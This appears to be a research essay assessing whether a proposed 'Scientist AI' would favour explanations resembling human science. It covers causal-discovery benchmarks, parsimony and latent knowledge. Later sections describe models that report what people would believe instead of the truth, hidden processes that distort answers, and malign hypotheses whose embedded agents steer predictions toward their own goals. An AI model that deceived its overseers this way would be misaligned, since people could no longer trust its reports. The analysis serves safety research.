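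Many of these attempts could still have had the right mechanism for the frequency. One equation is enough to predict the second crystal's frequency, because all its other properties are visible. The rest of the graph, which links those properties to each other, would matter if someone changed one of them and wanted to know the consequences. The same gap appeared when Yang and colleagues added hidden disturbances to properties other than the frequency. GPT-5-mini's accuracy hardly changed, but its F1 fell from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70.

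Replacing linear mechanisms with quadratic ones halved GPT-5-mini's accuracy, from 48% to 24%, without lowering its score for the causal links. The model still identified plausible causes but got the equation wrong, so a correct graph is not enough for prediction either.

Another test is relevant to the Scientist AI, which would read about experiments instead of running them. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a set of well-chosen interventions and their results, its accuracy with four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but it recovered the causal links less well than when it chose its own interventions. The records contained useful information about causes, but the model used them mainly to fit the equation for the frequency. GPT-5-mini was not trained to approximate a posterior over causal models, so a system trained to do this might use the same records better.

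Many attempts failed because the model stopped too soon. Successful and failed attempts both left about half the permitted interventions unused, but the failed ones usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted data the model had already collected. Bayesian inference checks hypotheses against the data automatically. Asking GPT-5-mini to do this check before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

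### Systems built to write theories

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a system called the Neural Theorizer on observations without any text. According to *BabyTheorist* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, the learner sees a scene before and after a change but not the operations that produced it. The learner has to explain the change by inferring a program that turns the first scene into the second.

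Baek and colleagues report that their system can explain new changes by recombining operations it has learned. For example, if a red square on the left becomes a blue square on the right, a suitable program would be "recolour, then move". If the system has learned these two operations separately, it can reuse "move" to explain a change in which the colour stays the same.

Unlike most symbolic regression programs, the Neural Theorizer has to find its own operations. But its designers decided that a theory would be a program made of reusable parts, all run by one shared model of how scenes change. Its success is evidence that this design works, but not that a network trained only to predict the second scene would develop the same structure.

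*Theorizer*, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes theories based on scientific literature. A user asks for a theory on some topic, and the system searches for papers, extracts the relevant findings and writes general laws. Each law comes with its scope, such as known exceptions, and the evidence for it. A law might state that A causes B, that X increases Y, or that a quantity has certain numerical limits. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) reports 2,856 theories drawn from 13,744 papers on artificial intelligence and language processing.

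These theories look like science because Theorizer is instructed to write laws and takes its material from scientists. They are not evidence for premise 3, and they cannot support premise 4, since people supplied the format and most of the concepts. Theorizer might still be useful in a Scientist AI as a source of candidate theories.

### Recalled laws and inferred ones

A language model that states Newton's law after seeing planetary data may have inferred the law from the data or recalled it from training. A symbolic regression program has no training text to recall, although its designers know the law and may choose operations that suit it. To rule out recall in language models, researchers have to change the law, as Huang and colleagues did with their hidden formulas.

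*NewtonBench* (2025) tests 11 language models on 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, with systematic changes to the standard laws. The models showed a clear but fragile ability to discover the altered laws by experiment. According to Wiemann and colleagues, the leading models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and a very small amount of noise halved their performance.

Changing a familiar law prevents a model from recalling the exact answer, but it may still recall the law's general form. DiscoverPhysics includes forces that weaken exponentially with distance and a world that expands like the universe, and physicists have written about both at length. A model that recognises one of these patterns has inferred something about the simulated world, but it has not invented the concept. CausaLab draws its causal graphs and constants at random, so no text contains the answer, but the model is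 still told the names of the variables and whether the equations are linear or quadratic.

A model may not use a concept even if it knows it. Astronomers infer unseen matter from its gravity, a well-known idea that the language models had almost certainly read about many times. But in the world with invisible particles, the models added a spring-like central force or exaggerated the pull of the visible particles instead of inferring that there were unseen ones.

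## Whether the favoured explanations would resemble human science

Premise 4 is that the mechanisms a Scientist AI favours would resemble those of human science, because the AI and human scientists would choose theories by similar standards. Simplicity is one of these standards, but scientists do not always mean the same thing by it, and some of their reasons for valuing it do not apply to machines.

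### Parsimony in scientific practice

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) review how scientists use parsimony, the principle of preferring simpler models. They call a model parsimonious "by constraints" if it can fit few patterns of data, and "by components" if it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or mechanisms. Adding a variable to a regression makes it less parsimonious in both ways. But quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles, has many components and makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints.

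Much of scientific practice fits premise 4. Scientists often start with a simple model and add to it until it captures the main features of the data. They ask for stronger evidence before accepting a more complex model, and they consider finding a simpler one a contribution in itself. Copernicus defended his Sun-centred system by arguing that nature "often prefers to endow one cause with many effects".

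Complex models have also been very successful, for example in predicting the shapes of proteins. Climate scientists combine the forecasts of dozens of models instead of choosing one, which is closer to the Bayesian average in the Scientist AI proposal than to a search for the shortest theory. According to Dubova and colleagues, researchers in parts of physics, biology and medicine are becoming less concerned with parsimony.

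Polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve illustrate one reason the favoured explanations might not resemble human science. Polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, because the fitting procedure can lead even a very flexible model to a smooth curve. At 7 bits per coefficient, the degree-3 polynomial takes 28 bits to write down and the degree-1,000 polynomial takes about 7,000. A simplicity prior would strongly favour the shorter one, but a scientist who only needs predictions could use either.

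Simple models are not always easier to understand. A formula with a single adjustable number can trace the outline of an elephant, but it is very hard to say what that number means. Academic economists have drawn wrong conclusions from a regression with just one variable. A model can also be simple because it omits something important. The price of a LEGO set can seem to rise with the minimum age on the box, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces.

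Dubova and colleagues conclude that scientists need both simple and complex models, for different purposes and at different stages of research. Premise 4 is therefore only about the part of human science that explains things by a few concise mechanisms. A system could have standards similar to those of scientists in general and still produce many complex theories.

### Simplicity preferences in people and networks

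People's preference for simple explanations may partly reflect the limits of human thinking. An online experiment with 202 people compared this preference with the one Bayes' rule implies. On each trial, participants saw two shapes, such as a point and a line, and ten dots scattered around a spot on one of them. They had to decide which shape the dots came from.

Bayes' rule favours the simpler shape when the evidence is balanced. Suppose seeds land with a standard deviation of 10 cm around their flower, and one bed is a single spot while the other is a narrow strip a metre long. If a seed lands equally far from the spot and the middle of the strip, that landing place is about four times as probable for a flower at the spot as for one in the strip, because seeds from many places in the strip would hardly ever land there. This is the Occam factor from the coin example.

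The researchers measured how strongly four kinds of complexity influenced people's choices. On their scale, 0 means no influence and 1 matches an ideal Bayesian. They then asked 201 other people to pick the shape closest to the centre of the dots, a task in which complexity should not matter.

| What makes a shape more complex | Asked which shape the dots came from | Asked which shape was closest |
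|---|---|---|
| More dimensions (a line instead of a point) | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| The best match lies at the edge of the shape | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Greater size | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| The way the shape curves near the best match | 2.21 | 2.27 |

People gave dimensions more than four times their proper weight and gave size less than a quarter of its proper weight. Those whose weights were furthest from the ideal tended to be less accurate, most clearly for dimensions and curvature. People also favoured simpler shapes when the task gave them no reason to.

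The researchers also trained 50 neural networks on each task. Networks that learned to identify the source of the dots were more accurate than people, and their preferences were closer to the ideal. Networks that learned to pick the closest shape had almost no preference for simplicity. The networks' preference came from the training task, whereas people seem to have it before they start the task.

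The human weights may be uneven because people rely on what is easy to assess. Noticing that a line has one more dimension than a point is easier than considering every place where the flower could have stood. If scientists judge theories in the same way, they may penalise extra parts too much and a wide range of predictions too little. A system close to the Bayesian ideal would then sometimes rank theories differently than they do. However, choosing between shapes is far simpler than choosing between theories, and the participants were not selected for scientific training.

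### More data and unfamiliar variables

The length of the best theory also depends on how much data there is. Dubova and colleagues note that psychologists often find only straight-line trends, although most psychologists believe that human psychology is far more intricate. Their data are too few and too noisy to reveal more. A system with much more data could justify longer theories, which might use variables that people have no names for.

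In an invented example, doctors want to predict how quickly patients will recover from an operation. The concept "inflammation" takes 10 bits to name and predicts fairly well. A weighted sum of the activity of 300 genes predicts better, saving half a bit per patient. Stating the sum takes about 6,400 bits, because each gene needs 14.3 bits to identify it among 20,000 and 7 more for its weight. The sum therefore gives the shorter total description only after about 12,800 patients. By this measure, inflammation is the better choice for a hospital with 500 patients, and the sum is better for a system with a million patients' records.

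The simplicity prior might break such a theory into smaller mechanisms, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows some mechanisms to be complex numerical formulas. For example, readers could check the arithmetic in a sum of the effects of 300 genes without understanding what the result represents.

Existing science also depends on which experiments people chose to run. Dubova and other researchers simulated a community of scientists whose theories could not fully describe their world. Some simulated scientists used their theories to choose experiments, such as ones that would decide between two rival theories, and others chose at random. Random experiments led to more informative and more accurate theories in every setting tested. Human concepts may therefore partly reflect early theories that led scientists to study some questions and neglect others. A Scientist AI would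 have the same problem if all its theories were inadequate, since it would also propose experiments based on how well they could separate its current theories.

A system could still produce science-like explanations by simplifying a complex model. Dubova and colleagues describe psychologists who fitted a large machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions, then used it to refine simpler theories of moral judgment. They report that simple models learned directly from data often capture less of the useful structure than simple models derived from a complex one. This suggests a practical way to get readable theories from machines, but such a theory would summarise the complex model, and the system might not use it to make predictions.

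A physicist can know the equations for flowing water and still judge a stream by quick intuition that is hard to put into words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts a similar division in the Scientist AI, where the network's direct answers would remain mostly uninterpretable even if its theories were readable.

### Physics and chemistry together

*Layered Monoidal Theories* (2025) describes the usual picture of human science as layers built on fundamental physics, each with its own vocabulary, rules and laws. Each layer leaves out more detail than the one below it. Chemistry has words for interactions between molecules that are too complex for the language of particle physics, and biology can describe what a cell does for an organism.

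Bengio and colleagues expect theories such as physics and chemistry to coexist in the same causal model, even where their claims overlap. They attribute this to both limited data and limited computing power. Limited data can explain why rival theories survive, but more data about molecules would not eliminate chemistry in favour of physics, so limited computing power is the better explanation in this case.

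Even very powerful systems would face that limit. An exact quantum description of n particles with two possible states each generally takes 2^n numbers. For 40 particles, this is about 1.1 trillion. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle only 20 more particles. Approximations can handle many more, but a system predicting the behaviour of a cell would still need concepts above the level of quantum physics.

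There is good reason to expect learned models to use levels of explanation, but not necessarily the same levels as human science. Chemists group atoms by element and reactions by the bonds that form and break. Another grouping might allow some predictions to be made with just as little computation, and a learned model would not have to use the grouping that is easiest to teach or draw.

Overlapping levels also create a technical difficulty. In a simple gas, the temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Neither causes the other, because they describe the same state of the gas at two levels. A causal model that contains both variables must connect them without treating one as a cause of the other. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles constraints and abstraction better than their present one, and leave this to later work. *Layered Monoidal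 Theories*, which proposes a mathematical treatment of levels, does not cover the relation between thermodynamics and statistical mechanics.

### Agreement between networks

If different networks trained on the same data learn the same variables, those variables probably reflect something about the data and not just the design of one network. For example, small networks of several designs learned to represent numbers with a few waves when trained on modular addition, and seven language models trained on Othello developed similar internal features.

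But different models can converge on a solution that people don't use. The modular addition networks, for example, converged on rotations, which is not how people add. Large language models are also weak evidence for premise 4, because they can learn their concepts from human text.

Networks trained on physical data without text are more informative. In the experiments on planetary orbits, networks trained on the same physics learned either the ellipse or the force, depending on how many past positions the designers let them use. Both descriptions belong to human science, which counts in favour of premise 4, but the researchers had looked specifically for ellipses and forces, so their results would not have shown a variable that no physicist has thought of.

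### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a system's internal variables matched those of science, it might not report them in its answers, because training on human answers can reward a system for predicting what people would say instead of stating what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge".

A system that monitors a freezer full of vaccines might learn to predict its sensor readings by tracking both the temperature and whether the thermometer is stuck. People might then train it to answer "Are the vaccines cold?" using answers they gave after looking at the thermometer. The system could learn to report the temperature it has inferred, or to predict what someone looking at the thermometer would say. Both rules give the same answers whenever the thermometer works.

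Now suppose the thermometer is stuck in 20 of 10,000 training cases, and people give the wrong answer each time. A rule that predicts people's answers fits all 10,000 cases. A rule that reports the truth misses those 20, so encoding the answers with it takes about 208 more bits. The truthful rule gets more posterior weight only if it is more than 208 bits shorter. It could well be longer, because it has to identify which of the system's internal quantities is the temperature, while a system that has read a lot of human text already has a model of what people say. Correcting the 20 answers would make the truthful rule fit better, but people can correct only the mistakes they notice.

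The Scientist AI's training data would record these answers as things people said, so the 20 mistakes would not count as evidence that the vaccines were cold. Bengio and colleagues also want to make the system's reasoning visible. A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements relevant to a question. The main network, the Predictor, then estimates their probabilities, and the final answer depends on these estimates. Training also adjusts the network through these statements, so they have to help it predict.

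For the freezer, the Explainer might propose the statement "the thermometer works". If the network gives this a probability of 0.99, and gives "the vaccines are cold" a probability of 0.99 if the thermometer works and 0.3 if it is stuck, the answer should be

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.983.

The training objective would penalise an answer of 0.5 because it would contradict the explanation. The objective would not detect a contradiction if the network treated the thermometer as working whenever people believed it was. Finding that mistake would require other evidence, such as a later test showing that the vaccines had spoiled.

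Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have solved only part of the problem. A network might contain knowledge that it cannot express in words, and a hidden process in its parameters might distort important answers while producing mostly coherent explanations. They argue that seriously dangerous distortions would have to be coordinated across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce that coordination by accident. Even if they are right, their argument addresses safety more than premise 4, because a network could give a harmless explanation in the language of science that doesn't match everything it has learned.

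### A strategic agent in a short hypothesis

Reporting the posterior accurately would not ensure safety if the posterior favoured a dangerous theory. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the concern, citing Paul Christiano's 2016 work, that some hypotheses could explain the data and also contain hidden goals.

The argument is easiest to follow with Solomonoff's prior, which depends on a program's length but not its running time. A short program could state the laws of some other universe and simulate it until intelligent beings evolved there. If those beings worked out that someone was using such a prior to make important decisions, they could arrange for part of their universe to reproduce that person's data. The program would then predict the data correctly, and the beings could change the pattern whenever they chose so that the next prediction served their goals.

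This hypothesis could even be shorter than the true one. Suppose the laws of our universe take 300 bits, and specifying where in it our data come from takes another 200. The laws of the other universe also take 300 bits, but its inhabitants put their copy of the data somewhere that takes only 150 bits to specify. The hypothesis that our data come from their copy is then 50 bits shorter than the true one, so it has 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if they were similar to these, the favoured theory would not resemble human science.

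*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that adding an agent to a theory takes extra bits, which reduce the theory's prior weight. This is a good reply when the agent is added to an already complete theory, but it does not answer Christiano's argument, in which the agents follow from short laws and need no separate description.

The paper's other reply is that the network has limited computation, and working out an agent's long-term plans would leave less of it for predicting the data. A theory that required this would fit worse in practice and lose weight. Simulating a whole universe would take far more computation, so the reply is much stronger in that case. The paper still calls for more research on the problem.

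Bengio and colleagues add that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being such an agent itself, because its answers don't serve any goals of its own. If a theory with such an agent gained most of the posterior weight, people could discover this by asking the system to explain the data. The system would also assign a high probability to the agent's harmful acts, so its safety check would tend to withhold answers.

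This is convincing for an agent within our world, such as a fraudster who wrote some of the documents in the training data. It is less convincing for agents who control the predictions themselves, because their hypothesis would also supply the answer to whether an action is harmful. Requiring future events to share mechanisms with past ones would not exclude such a hypothesis either, because "the agents decide" could be the mechanism both while the predictions are correct and after they become false.

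The best protection is therefore limited computing power, but it weakens as the system gets more powerful. In the limit of ample computing, where Bengio and colleagues' accuracy results apply, a prior based only on description length does not penalise long calculations. The designers could add such a penalty, as Schmidhuber did in his speed prior, but they would then have to decide how much longer a faster theory may be.
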